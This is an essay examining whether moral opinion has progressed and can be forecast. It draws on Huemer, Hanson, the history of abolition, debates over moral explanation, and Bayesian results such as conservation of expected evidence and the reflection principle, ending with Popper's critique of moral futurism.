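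Huemer's evidence for the first premise covers war, torture, slavery, votes for women, racial segregation and more. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery. Much of this evidence concerns law and behaviour, which can change for reasons other than opinion (better policing also reduces murder), but he quotes past opinions too. Aristotle described the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting, and Émile Zola thought that the end of war might be the end of humanity.

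For the second premise, Huemer considers genetic and cultural explanations of moral change. Natural selection is far too slow to explain why open racism became disreputable in the United States after the 1960s, and there is no sign that racists began having fewer children. Culture explains why a child today grows up thinking slavery wrong, but not why the culture changed. Historians can explain single cases, such as Abraham Lincoln's decision to free slaves partly to win a war. But Huemer finds it hard to believe that unrelated local events ended slavery in every country while other unrelated events made war less glorious and gave women the vote.

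His own explanation starts with the fact that some people are less biased than others. In a society with badly mistaken values, a few people notice some of the mistakes, though rarely all. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to have influential jobs, so opinion shifts a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. John Locke defended religious toleration in 1689 but would not extend it to atheists. Once toleration of other religions was normal, people found it easier to see that atheists deserved it too.

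Huemer thinks slavery's injustice explains its abolition by making abolition predictable, though he allows that moral facts, like mathematical ones, may cause nothing. He reasons that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is seriously unjust, so people would probably come to regard it as unjust. People also tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. Similarly, anyone who knows that 91 is 7 times 13 can predict that pupils who think it is prime will change their minds if they keep checking, even though the number has no causal effect on them.

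This amounts to a rule for forecasting the direction of moral change, but not its timing. In about 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men. Suppose he was right that it should not be punished, and had used Huemer's rule to predict that the law would change. The rule would not have let him predict that England and Wales would take until 1967 to begin decriminalizing it.

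### Has opinion moved in one direction?

Huemer says it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but his own paper contains a likely example. He remarks that people in strongly Christian or Islamic communities would have been more likely to accept homosexuality if they had been born in ancient Greece, so attitudes must have hardened at some point. The decline of slavery also reversed. The practice had more or less died out in England by about 1200, but English merchants and planters later built some of the harshest slave colonies in history.

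The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who rejects Huemer's conclusion, adds the genocides and world wars of the 20th century. He still accepts that there has been a general liberal trend that needs explaining.

A realist can answer that people lose knowledge in other fields too. The British navy largely eliminated scurvy with lemon juice around 1800, then switched to less effective lime juice, and by 1900 many doctors had the wrong theory of the disease. Occasional reversals are therefore compatible with learning. But if reversals of moral opinion have been as common as advances, "learning" is the wrong word for the change. Nobody has systematically counted the reversals and advances.

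Robin Hanson has a different objection to the first premise. In *Testing Moral Progress*, he points out that convergence means opinions become more alike, and he doubts that they vary less now than they did thousands of years ago. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 10% to 40% in one country and from 30% to 80% in another. Both have become more liberal, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 40.

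Slavery shows why agreement by itself proves little. If *p* is the share of governments that permit it, the variance among them is *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when nearly all permit slavery, peaks at 0.25 when half do, and is zero when none do. Governments today agree in prohibiting slavery, but in 1700 they mostly agreed in permitting it. Huemer could reply that today's agreement has survived a long public argument, while the earlier one had faced hardly any. That is a good reply if argument is what changed people's minds.

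### Wealth as a rival explanation

Hanson thinks wealth explains the trend better. He relies on the same link between income and values as modernization theory, and adds that much of the variation in values between countries lies along one dimension. When a country has an unusual jump in wealth, it also has an unusual jump along that dimension. If wealth is the common cause, that explains why attitudes to women, war and punishment changed together.

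Huemer objects that aristocrats in the past were rich and secure but not at all liberal. Hanson replies that the wealth of a society can have effects that personal wealth does not. Rich people save a larger share of their income, for example, but rich societies do not. He adds that, within a country, people with these values are no richer than their neighbours. That isn't true of every issue, since richer Americans are considerably more accepting of same-sex relations than poorer ones.

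Huemer also doubts that evolution could have given people genes that make them liberal only in rich societies, because until recently there were no rich societies. Hanson considers this irrelevant, because people might happen to be built so that prosperity changes their values, whether or not the change helps them survive.

Hanson then argues that moral learning fits the history badly. If people learn from experience and thought, opinion should change fastest when they get the most new information, so a realist has to explain why so much of the change is recent. A fairly good answer is that about seven in eight adults can read today, compared with about one in eight in 1820, and that there are many more people to have ideas and criticize them.

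His next point is harder to answer. People who know what foreigners believe should learn from them, so moral learning might explain why the world's average opinion changes, but not why countries continue to differ. (He also argues that a rational learner's expectations should not drift steadily in one direction.) A realist can say that governments censor foreign ideas and that people distrust moral advice from abroad. This is plausible, but it implies that people are much worse at learning about morality than about medicine.

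Wealth could also change moral opinions by helping people learn moral truths. Rich countries have more astronomers than poor ones, and their citizens have more accurate beliefs about Jupiter's moons. Both wealth and the moons themselves help to explain those beliefs. Similarly, wealth might give people the schooling, safety and spare time to notice moral mistakes.

One way to test whether wealth itself makes people liberal is to look at countries that became rich without much change in education or public debate. If it does, oil wealth should have the same effect as other wealth. Qatar is among the richest countries in the world per person, but it still criminalizes sex between men. Even if schooling had a stronger effect than wealth, that would not prove that people were learning moral truths, since schools also pass on the opinions of the people who run them.

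Hanson asks why wealth shouldn't explain the whole pattern if we already need it to explain part. Nobody would make this argument about belief in Jupiter's moons, because we can see them through a telescope. For moral truths, Huemer relies instead on an analogy with mathematics, which someone who already doubts that moral truths exist has little reason to accept.

### Random walks and linked causes

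Moral opinion may seem to have improved only because people judge the past by the values they ended up with. Schwitzgebel (2025) suggests a way to test this in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice*. He imagines rating each culture from −1 to +1 on 26 values, such as racial equality or sexual purity. If values follow a random walk, they drift in no particular direction and no position is especially hard to leave. If history bends towards justice, cultures should tend to move towards the correct values and stay near them.

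A simple equation covers both possibilities:

next value = present value + *k* × (destination − present value) + chance

In a random walk, *k* is zero. If *k* is instead 0.1 and the destination is 0.8, a culture that starts at −0.6 will on average reach about 0.3 after ten steps. A culture that starts at 1.0, beyond the destination, will on average fall to about 0.87. A researcher with ratings of many cultures over many centuries could look for movement toward the destination from both sides.

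Finding that different cultures' moral opinions move in the same direction would count against a random walk, but it would not show that the destination was morally correct. Schwitzgebel credits Francois Kammerer with suggesting that capitalism might be pulling cultures in one direction. Another reader proposes a random walk with momentum, where a society that happens to start moving in one direction tends to continue. Some changes may also last because they give people the power to defend them. Once women can vote, for example, a party that wants to take the vote away has to win an election in which women vote.

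Hopster argues that the coincidence Huemer describes is less unlikely than it looks, because the changes were not independent. Campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments from campaigners against slavery. Independence movements copied one another, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after living through the same war. If nine issues each had an even chance of moving in a liberal direction, and moved independently, all nine would do so once in 512 cases. If they fell into three independent groups, and the issues within each group always moved together, all nine would do so once in eight cases.

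Huemer can reply that these links explain why attitudes moved together but not why they became more liberal. Ideas about racial hierarchy also spread from country to country. Hopster answers partly by pointing out that people dislike inconsistency. Someone who demands rights for himself and denies them to others has to find a relevant difference between himself and them, and bad excuses become harder to defend as more groups join the debate. Hopster concedes that a society can also become consistent by taking rights from everyone, so he adds other influences, such as the demands of trade between strangers and the lessons people drew from Nazi rule.

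Realists may be able to use the word "lessons" to support their view. If people learned from the war that contempt for an ethnic group leads to mass murder, and mass murder is wrong, then they learned something relevant to morality. Hopster can accept this without accepting that the wrongness of murder is independent of what anyone thinks. He and the realists would then disagree less about what happened in history than about how to describe it.

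Another problem is that realism by itself implies only that opinion should move towards the correct values, whichever those are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a realist in 1700 gave liberal values a 30% chance of being correct, and thought a liberal trend 80% likely if they were correct and 10% likely if they were not. Her overall probability for a liberal trend would have been 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. A moral sceptic who expected commerce to make people more tolerant might easily have given the same figure, in which case the trend would favour neither of them. Huemer answers that liberal values fit together so well that they were a strong candidate from the start. But it is hard for anyone raised in a liberal society to judge how plausible those values would have seemed in 1700.

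### Old arguments and new tools

Hanson's other argument is about who made the supposed discoveries. On Overcoming Bias, he contrasts morality with statistics. When a researcher uses a chi-squared test, we can trace it back through teachers to the statistician who invented it, and see that it does something older tools could not. He thinks morality is more like deciding where to keep things at home. People have reasons for putting the plates in one cupboard rather than another, and each household gets better at it, but the reasons hardly improve from one century to the next. Our homes are nicer than our ancestors' mainly because we are richer.

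Huemer's account does not require inventions of this kind. He describes reformers as correcting particular errors, and Hanson allows that people may slowly be making fewer errors in applying old principles. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, documents the effect of an argument on William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister in South Carolina who owned slaves and edited a proslavery newspaper. In 1835 he read a textbook chapter which argued that slavery violates the right to personal liberty, and found that he could not refute it without giving up his republican principles. He went on defending slavery for a while but later freed the people he had enslaved, though few slaveholders did anything similar.

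Some moral ideas have inventors. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and four years later the United Nations adopted a convention against it. However, Francis Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883, and teachers and governments spread that idea too. Tracing an idea to its inventor can show that ideas influence behaviour, but not that the successful ones are true.

### Would anyone have predicted abolition in 1780?

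Abolition is Huemer's best-known case, and it is hard to explain under nearly every theory of moral change. In the 1780s traders shipped about 80,000 captives a year from Africa, more than in any earlier decade. Britain was one of the world's richest countries and led the slave trade. A forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted more slavery, and one who expected wealth to make people humane would have had to explain why it had not yet done so in Britain.

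There were some signs of change. An English court had ruled in 1772 that a master could not force an enslaved man, James Somerset, to leave the country. Quakers in Philadelphia had forbidden their members to own slaves in 1776, and Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780. But these decisions affected only places where slavery was small and economically marginal, not the sugar colonies.

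An economist might still have predicted abolition if slavery was about to become unprofitable. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that this is roughly what happened. In his account, profits from slavery helped pay for British industry. The American Revolution then cut the sugar islands off from cheap supplies, and their economies declined. Manufacturers wanted free trade and resented the planters' protected market. Williams thought the humanitarian campaigners mattered, but succeeded because slavery was no longer worth protecting.

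Seymour Drescher challenged the claim of decline in *Econocide* (1977). He found that the slave colonies accounted for at least as large a share of Britain's overseas trade just before 1807, when Parliament banned the slave trade, as they had before the American Revolution. A slave revolt had destroyed much of the sugar industry in French Saint-Domingue, which raised demand for British sugar, and Britain had captured new land suitable for plantations. On this evidence, the serious decline came after abolition, and partly because of it. Drescher (2011) reviews half a century of this debate in *Antislavery Debates*. Some later historians have revived part of Williams's case by pointing to a glut of sugar just before 1807.

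If Drescher is right, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of plantation profits would still have failed to predict abolition. That makes it more likely that moral opposition played an important part, as Huemer's account requires, but it does not show that the opposition was bound to arise or to win.

The historian Christopher Brown doubts that abolition was inevitable. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he rejects the usual arguments that growing wealth and education made it so. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he explains that the American Revolution created the conditions that made the British abolition movement possible, though it did not cause the movement. During the dispute, Americans and Britons blamed each other for slavery, which turned an old evil into a political embarrassment. Without the war, the people who began the campaign in the late 1780s might have taken up another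 cause.

The timing also depended on events. In 1792 the House of Commons voted by a large majority to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords did not agree. By 1796 the Terror in France and the revolt in Saint-Domingue had made abolition look dangerous, and the campaign lost about a decade.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that slavery could have survived into a world with modern technology. Industry certainly does not always need free workers. Enslaved men worked in the ironworks of Richmond, Virginia, before the American Civil War, and Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work in its factories and on its farms.

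This uncertainty is as awkward for Huemer as for Hanson. Huemer says that slavery's injustice made its abolition probable, but if Brown is right, there was a real chance that abolition would not happen. A realist can reply that luck affected only when slavery was abolished, just as Alfred Russel Wallace would still have published the theory of natural selection if Charles Darwin had died young.

That comparison is a reason to look for independent discoveries that slavery is wrong. The bishop Gregory of Nyssa attacked slaveholding in a fourth-century sermon, and the Chinese ruler Wang Mang banned the slave trade in AD 9, though he withdrew the ban within a few years. So some people apparently recognized the wrong without help from British campaigners, but their view did not spread. Many later abolitions were not independent, since Britain used treaties and its navy to press other countries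 to end the trade.

Hopster, following the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, suggests that people had lacked a practical alternative to slavery. Once wage labour was common, they could imagine an economy without slaves, and old arguments became persuasive. A realist can accept this too, but then predicting when opinion will change depends in large part on economic history.

### Jefferson's prediction

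Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder, predicted emancipation. In his 1821 autobiography, he wrote that nothing was "more certainly written in the book of fate" than the freedom of the enslaved. The Jefferson Memorial displays that sentence but leaves out the next one, in which he called it just as certain that "the two races, equally free, cannot live in the same government".

The trend gave little support to Jefferson's forecast that slavery would end. American censuses counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and 1.54 million in 1820. At that rate of growth, there would have been 4.4 million in 1860, not far from the actual figure of just under 4 million. For those 40 years, someone who ignored the morality of slavery and extended the curve would have looked like a better forecaster than Jefferson. The same curve gives 5.7 million for 1870, but the United States had abolished slavery in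 1865.

Jefferson had long considered slavery wrong, and his confidence that it would end may well have come from that belief. If so, he is an example of the forecaster in Huemer's story, who sees an injustice and expects it to end. But his moral judgement did not help him foresee how slavery would end or what could follow. In the 1780s he had hoped that emancipation would come with the masters' consent, but it took a civil war. He was also wrong that black and white citizens could not live under one government, probably in part because he believed black people were inferior.

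Jefferson's life is evidence against another step in Huemer's explanation, that people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. He enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed only a handful. When a young neighbour, Edward Coles, asked him in 1814 to speak out for emancipation, he replied that this was a task for the young. After he died, his heirs sold about 130 people to pay his debts.

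### Did slavery's injustice help to end it?

The political philosopher Joshua Cohen gives injustice a more concrete role in explaining moral change. *The arc of the moral universe* (Cohen 1997) starts from the interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity that enslaved people shared with everyone else. Cohen argues that slavery was unjust because it violated those interests in ways that nobody could justify to enslaved people, and that the same violations made slavery hard to maintain.

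Enslaved people ran away, worked slowly and rebelled, so owners had to pay for guards, patrols and punishments. People with no personal stake could also recognize the injustice of slavery and turn against it. One campaigner estimated that about 300,000 people in Britain gave up slave-grown sugar around 1791.

The end of slavery in the British colonies fits this account fairly well. At Christmas 1831, up to 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica joined a strike that became a revolt. The authorities killed or executed more than 500 of them, and the news strengthened the campaign in Britain. Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833. But resistance could also delay abolition, as the revolt in Saint-Domingue had done in the 1790s. Enslaved people had also been resisting since ancient times, so resistance alone does not explain why slavery ended in the 19th century.

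Blake (2012), reviewing *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, doubts that knowing an institution is unjust helps much in predicting whether it will survive, because people are good at persuading themselves that an unjust arrangement is just. He considers economic inequality in the United States deeply unjust, but sees no sign that the injustice is bringing it to an end. He also asks what counts as the end of an institution, since the United States abolished slavery in 1865 but southern states later restored many of its worst features under segregation.

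Cohen and Blake could both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that an institution that is not unjust has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, and that injustice doubles this to 0.2%. Over a century, injustice then raises the chance that the institution ends from about 10% to 18%. Injustice would be an important part of why such institutions ended, but a forecaster should still bet that any particular one will last another hundred years. Over a thousand years, injustice raises the chance from 63% to 86%.

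### Injustice or only the interests?

An obvious objection to Cohen's explanation is that the beatings, the separated families and the desire for freedom may explain the change by themselves, in which case mentioning injustice would add nothing.

Gilbert Harman raised a general version of this problem in 1977. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the best explanation of what she sees includes a proton. When someone sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks "that's wrong", we can explain the thought by the fire, the cat's pain and the person's upbringing. Schechter sums up Harman's challenge in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* as the claim that the best explanation of our moral beliefs does not involve moral facts.

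Nicholas Sturgeon replied by asking what would have happened if the moral facts had been different. His example, given in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is that the movement against American slavery would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. So the badness of slavery seems to have affected what people did.

Whether people would still have opposed slavery if it had not been wrong depends on how we imagine the change. Sturgeon imagines a milder form of slavery, perhaps one where owners could not sell children away from their parents, and it is plausible that fewer people would have campaigned against it. Harman imagines every whipping and every sale staying exactly the same, with only the wrongness removed, and people would surely have reacted in the same way. But most philosophers think Harman's case is impossible, because two situations cannot differ morally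 unless they also differ in some other respect. Similarly, a pan of water could not be cold if its molecules moved exactly as they do when it boils.

Sturgeon's claim about slavery also needs historical support. According to notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, he wanted to explain why widespread opposition to slavery arose when it did, and mainly in Britain, France and the English- and French-speaking parts of North America. He suggested that slavery in British America was worse than older forms and worse than slavery in Latin America. This is doubtful, because the enslaved population of the United States grew through births, while Brazilian planters imported millions of Africans, partly to replace people who had died. Yet Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.

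A better defence of moral explanations uses the idea of a programme explanation, which Sinclair (2011) discusses in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*. If a glass cracks because the water in it is at 100°C, particular molecules crack it. But citing the temperature also conveys that the glass would have cracked if other molecules had struck it, which a list of the molecules would not. David Brink argues similarly that in South Africa before 1990, slightly different restrictions would still have been oppressive and led to protest, so it is more informative to cite the oppression than the details of the law.

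Events partly support his view. In 1986 the government repealed the pass laws, which had restricted where black South Africans could live and work, but the unrest continued. This might have surprised someone who attributed the protests to those laws, but not someone who attributed them to a wider injustice.

But a less moral description would have supported the prediction just as well. Brink's own term was "racial oppression", which Sinclair replaced with "injustice" to suit his discussion. An observer who noted only that the government still denied black people the vote, and that they wanted it, would also have predicted more protest, even if he approved of apartheid.

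Sinclair accepts that some moral explanations are good ones but denies that moral realism follows from this. Leiter (2007), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, goes further and finds no reason to think that moral facts belong in the best causal explanation of anything we experience. Cohen's argument may still hold if either of them is right. If slavery's injustice consists in the way it violates people's interests, then explaining slavery's end by those violations also explains it by its injustice. But injustice is then part of the explanation only because it is something a person could observe without calling it unjust.

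### Could a forecaster do without moral insight?

Even if moral truths do help to explain moral change, a forecaster may be able to ignore them. Suppose injustice affects opinion only through things that anyone can record, such as revolts, petitions and the arguments people find convincing. Then

P(change | these signs and the injustice) = P(change | these signs)

and a forecaster who has the signs gains nothing from knowing that the practice is unjust. The cholera forecaster could likewise have done quite well by the 1880s if she had read about the experiments and noticed which theory was winning, without understanding the disease.

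In 1850 that method would have helped her much less, because most of the experiments were still to come. The moral counterpart is a practice that hardly anyone has yet questioned, so there are no petitions to count and few arguments to score. If Huemer is right that people tend to discover such wrongs eventually, someone who could already see that the practice was wrong would know something about future opinion that was not in the available data.

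On Cohen's account, the advantage would be smaller for some practices than for others. Enslaved people could revolt, which harmed the people who profited from slavery. Farm animals cannot organize, and people not yet born cannot protest. If our treatment of them is unjust, only the sympathy of others is likely to change it.

Forecasting this way also requires being right about morality. Someone who expects the truth to prevail but has mistaken moral views, as Alexander Stephens did when he defended slavery, will make worse forecasts than someone who just follows the polls.

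## Whether a predicted opinion is a reason to adopt it now

Suppose a woman is unsure whether eating meat is wrong, and a forecaster with an excellent record tells her that by 2060 she will be almost certain that it is. Whether she should change her mind now depends on why her opinion will change. If it will change because she learns something, there seems little point in waiting. But if she will only be copying her neighbours, the forecast gives her information about them but no evidence that eating meat is wrong.

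### Expected belief and present belief

Many philosophers and statisticians treat belief as a matter of degree, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. In the Bayesian version of this view, a rational person revises her degrees of belief by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. If P(t) is her degree of belief now and P(t+1) is her degree of belief after the next piece of evidence, then

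E[P(t+1)] = P(t)

where E[ ] is an average over the outcomes she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. They also use it to define a fair game, in which a player's expected wealth after the next bet equals her wealth now.

The Alignment Forum's article *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives the property for one yes-or-no observation. Let *H* be a claim and *O* the observation. Her new degree of belief will be P(*H*|*O*) if she observes *O*, and P(*H*|not *O*) if she doesn't. The weighted average of the two is

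P(*H*|*O*) × P(*O*) + P(*H*|not *O*) × P(not *O*) = P(*H* and *O*) + P(*H* and not *O*) = P(*H*)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second works because *O* either happens or doesn't.

Suppose she thinks that boiling lobsters alive is wrong if they feel pain and fine if they don't, and she is 40% sure that they do. Researchers are about to test whether hungry lobsters will give up food to avoid an electric shock. She thinks there is an 80% chance they will if they feel pain and a 30% chance if they don't, so the overall chance is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. If the lobsters give up the food, her confidence that they feel pain should rise to 0.32/0.5, or 64%. If they don't, it should fall to 0.08/0.5, or 16%. Because the two results are equally likely, her expected confidence after the test is the average of 64% and 16%, which is the same 40% she has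 now.

A person can sometimes predict which way her belief will move. If someone rolls a die out of her sight, she should be 5/6 sure that it isn't a six. When she looks, there is a 5/6 chance that her belief will rise by 1/6, to certainty, and a 1/6 chance that it will fall by 5/6, to zero. A small rise is likely, but the average change is zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes in his post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that nobody can design a plan for gathering evidence that they expect, on average, to move their belief in a chosen direction.

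The larger the rise in her belief, the less confident she can be that it will happen. Suppose her degree of belief is *p*, and *c* is the chance that it will ever reach some higher level *q*. If she stopped revising it when it reached *q*, her expected final belief would be at least *c* × *q*. It would also have to equal *p*, so *c* can't be more than *p*/*q*. Someone who is 20% sure of a claim therefore can't give more than a one in four chance that evidence will ever make her 80% sure. If she is certain that she will become 80% sure, either her present belief is too low or she expects to reason badly later.

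### Is moral opinion too predictable to be learning?

Hanson applies this result to history in *Testing Moral Progress*. He argues that rational learning should produce a random walk in people's expectations, but attitudes to slavery, war and women's rights have mostly followed steady trends. He makes the same argument in a Slate interview quoted in *Predicting Future Morality*. He takes this mismatch as one more reason to attribute the trends to wealth instead of moral discovery.

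American surveys support his claim that opinion drifts, at least since the 1970s. In the test by Strimling and colleagues, continuing past trends beat a forecast of no change, which should not have happened if moral opinions had followed a martingale.

But it can be rational to expect other people to change their minds in a particular direction. Suppose a teacher's pupils think whales are fish, and on Monday she is almost certain that by Friday they will think whales are mammals. The martingale rule concerns what a person can expect of her own future beliefs, given her own evidence. The teacher hasn't broken it, because she doesn't expect her own belief about whales to change. The pupils haven't broken it either, because they lack her evidence and don't know what she is going to teach them.

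This reply works less well once everyone knows about the forecast. If the teacher tells the class on Monday what they will believe on Friday, and they trust her, they should believe it straight away. By 2010 any American who followed the news could have known that acceptance of same-sex relations had been rising for 20 years. The remaining opponents didn't change their minds at once, perhaps because they expected only other people to change or thought the others were being misled.

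Another reply is that a population is not one agent. Suppose everyone in a country is 50% sure that divorce is acceptable. Each person knows that there is an argument that would settle the question for them, but has no idea which way. In fact it favours divorce, and each year it reaches 5% of the people who have not yet heard it. After *t* years the average degree of belief is

1 − 0.5 × 0.95^*t*

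which is 52.5% after one year and about 82% after 20. A statistician could forecast this curve quite accurately, although nobody in the country has reasoned badly. Each person's belief stays at 50% and then jumps once.

The example depends on people not noticing that everyone who hears the argument comes to accept divorce. Someone who noticed, and respected those people's judgement, would accept divorce without waiting to hear the argument herself. Hanson makes the same complaint about cultures that know one another's moral views and still disagree. In *Choose*, he says people can either treat moral views as claims about what is right within their own culture, or admit that humans absorb their culture's views in a way that isn't Bayesian.

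A believer in moral progress can also point out that someone who already knows the answer would calculate a different average. If lobsters do feel pain, there is an 80% chance that the woman's belief will rise to 64% and a 20% chance that it will fall to 16%, so someone who knows the truth should expect it to be 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 16, or about 54%. If lobsters don't feel pain, the figure is about 30%. The woman can't expect a rise herself because she doesn't know which average applies.

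The same is true in general. For a true claim *H*, and writing *P*′ for the later degree of belief,

E[*P*′ | *H* is true] = E[*P*′²] / P(*H*) ≥ P(*H*)

because the average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average. In other words, rational learners' belief in a true claim should rise on average, as seen by someone who knows that it is true. Huemer thinks liberal values are correct, so he can expect belief in them to have risen among people who were learning. However, Alexander Stephens could have used the same mathematics to predict growing acceptance of racial hierarchy. The calculation starts from the truth of a moral view and so can't establish it.

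These replies narrow Hanson's argument. A person who foresees a steady drift in her own opinion still has to explain why she hasn't already revised it, but a steady drift in average opinion doesn't show that individuals failed to learn.

The Bayesian framework may also be a poor fit for moral thought. People who change their minds about slavery often do so by thinking harder about facts they already knew, whereas a perfect Bayesian would have seen all the implications of those facts at once. Spohn (2023) gives an account of how present beliefs should relate to later ones, but restricts it to empirical matters because he thinks formal subjects need different methods. If moral truths are more like theorems than like empirical facts, they may fall outside such an account too. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, Beckstead replies that Bayesian updating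 is still a reasonable approximation of how people change their beliefs as they think. His example is a student trying to find out whether every differentiable function is continuous. Before she has a proof, each function she tries works somewhat like an observation and should make her more or less confident.

### Deferring to your future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule called the reflection principle. It requires a person's present belief in a claim *A*, on the supposition that she will later believe it to degree *r*, to be *r* already:

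P_now(*A* | P_later(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

If someone is sure she will be 90% confident in a moral claim next year, she should be 90% confident in it now. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 90% or 30%, she should be at 60% now.

One argument for the principle uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss for the person who accepts it. Suppose someone is 60% sure of *A* today but knows that she will be 90% sure tomorrow. Today she is willing to sell for 60 cents a ticket that pays $1 if *A* is true. Tomorrow she will be willing to buy it back for 90 cents. She loses 30 cents whether or not *A* is true, and she could have foreseen the loss.

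The bets don't show that people should always defer to their predicted opinions, because deferring would sometimes be silly. David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not start believing that she can fly. Van Fraassen (1995) observes that most of the early criticism involved cases like this, and he compares them to the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would affect his judgement. According to *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013), philosophers generally agree that people who are less than ideally rational need not treat their future selves as authorities.

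Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, explains when deference makes sense. A person should follow the reflection principle if she is certain that her later belief will come from true evidence and that she will respond to the evidence as the rules of probability require. When she is less than certain, she should apply a correction:

P_now(*A* | P_later(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*

where *D* is the amount by which she expects her later belief to exceed what the evidence will justify. In the LSQ case, the correction cancels the whole effect of the drug.

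Other cases need only a small correction. Briggs borrows the example of Persi, a magician so eloquent that you will become certain of whatever he reports about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he has seen the coin, and if he hasn't, he will guess. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he saw the coin and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. So if you learn now that you will later be certain the coin landed heads, you should now be 95% sure that it did, and *D* is 0.05.

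### What a foreseen moral change is worth

The same method applies to the woman who is unsure about meat. Say she is 40% sure that eating it is wrong when she hears that she will be 90% sure by 2060. She thinks there is a 60% chance that good evidence and arguments will have persuaded her, and a 40% chance that she will only be following fashion. In the first case she should be 90% sure now. In the second she should stay at 40%, because the forecast is not evidence about whether eating meat is wrong. Weighting the two cases by their chances, she should now be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40, or 70%, sure. *D*, the gap between that and the predicted 90%, is 20 points.

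A forecast that a person will change her moral opinion can be a reason for her to change it now, but the strength of that reason depends on why she expects to change. Extrapolating a trend doesn't show this, because a straight line fits the data equally well whether people are learning or conforming. The forecaster's track record doesn't show it either, since the effects of brainwashing can be highly predictable.

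Gallow's *Learning & Value Change* describes Daniel, who judges political scandals by the offender's party, whatever the details. Melissa, by contrast, sometimes finds that Democrats have acted wrongly and sometimes that Republicans have. Daniel's opinion of the next scandal is easy to predict, but it will be no guide to who did wrong. The woman could likewise ask whether she would still come to condemn meat if animals turned out to suffer less than she supposes. If she would, her future opinion is not much of a response to their suffering.

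Moral change raises a difficulty that LSQ does not, because it often alters what people count as a good reason. Briggs gives the example of an agnostic considering a university where the professors believe that people can choose their beliefs. She is 90% sure that studying there would make her believe in God. Briggs says the agnostic might think the university ruins people's standards of evidence, makes them sensitive to a new kind of evidence, or does some of both. If she thinks it only makes people sensitive to new evidence, she should treat her conversion as a sign that God exists and defer to it fully. If she thinks it does some of both, the conversion can still be a sign, but she should apply a correction, as in the Persi case.

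People apply the correction *D* by their present standards, which may be bad. A slaveholder who learned that he would one day sympathize with the people he enslaved could attribute this to sentimental corruption and subtract the whole effect, while still following Briggs's formula correctly. Someone in the feudal society Nagel describes might do the same with a forecast that she would come to value freedom of religion. A forecast is therefore useful mainly to people who already recognize good moral reasons when they meet them.

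Most opinion forecasts concern other people, so it matters how reliable those people will be. Suppose a majority in 2060 has a 70% chance of holding the correct view about meat, whichever view that is. If the woman is 40% sure that eating it is wrong and learns that the majority will think so, she should become 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%, sure. If the majority has a 50% chance of being right, she should stay at 40%. If it has only a 30% chance, she should drop to about 22%. People in 2060 will know more than she does about animals, but they may also have forgotten things or have new interests to protect.

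She should also avoid counting the same reason twice. Suppose the forecaster predicts the change because he has noticed that arguments about animal suffering are persuasive. She can read those arguments today and judge them herself. After that, the prediction that other people will accept them adds only some evidence about how the arguments look to others. A forecast is more useful when it points to reasons nobody has yet discovered, but a method based on existing arguments or past surveys is unlikely to detect those.

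Anyone who adopts a predicted opinion also has to choose which future date to take it from. In 1904, when Galton was promoting eugenics, a good forecaster might have predicted that it would become respectable, and more than 30 American states later passed compulsory sterilization laws. A better forecaster might also have predicted that it would be in disgrace by the end of the century. Someone who had adopted the opinion of 1930 early would have needed a reason to abandon it for the opinion of 2000. Being later can't be reason enough, since people in 2100 may disagree again.

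### Moral futurism

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked the idea that whatever will prevail is right. He called this idea moral futurism and found it in Marx's theory of history, in which the victory of the working class is inevitable. He argued that moral futurism was another form of moral positivism, the doctrine that existing power decides what is right. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Hegel justified the standards of the existing state, while Marx looked to the power of the future.

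Popper objects that neither doctrine leaves room for moral criticism. Someone who thinks the present or the coming order defines what is right can't condemn that order. If the futurist accuses a conservative of siding with the powerful, the conservative can reply that the futurist is siding with those who will be powerful later. Whether to accept a morality because it is going to win is a moral question, and Popper thought we couldn't answer it by knowing the future.

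Popper also thought that the doctrine was dangerous in practice. In an essay reprinted in The Great Ideas (2022), he writes that the claim to have proved socialism inevitable, much as astronomers predict an eclipse, holds "a frightening moral danger". People who are certain how history will end can come to see deaths along the way as necessary. Popper had briefly been a communist in Vienna in 1919, but he left after the police shot several young demonstrators and he felt that his party's ideas shared the blame.

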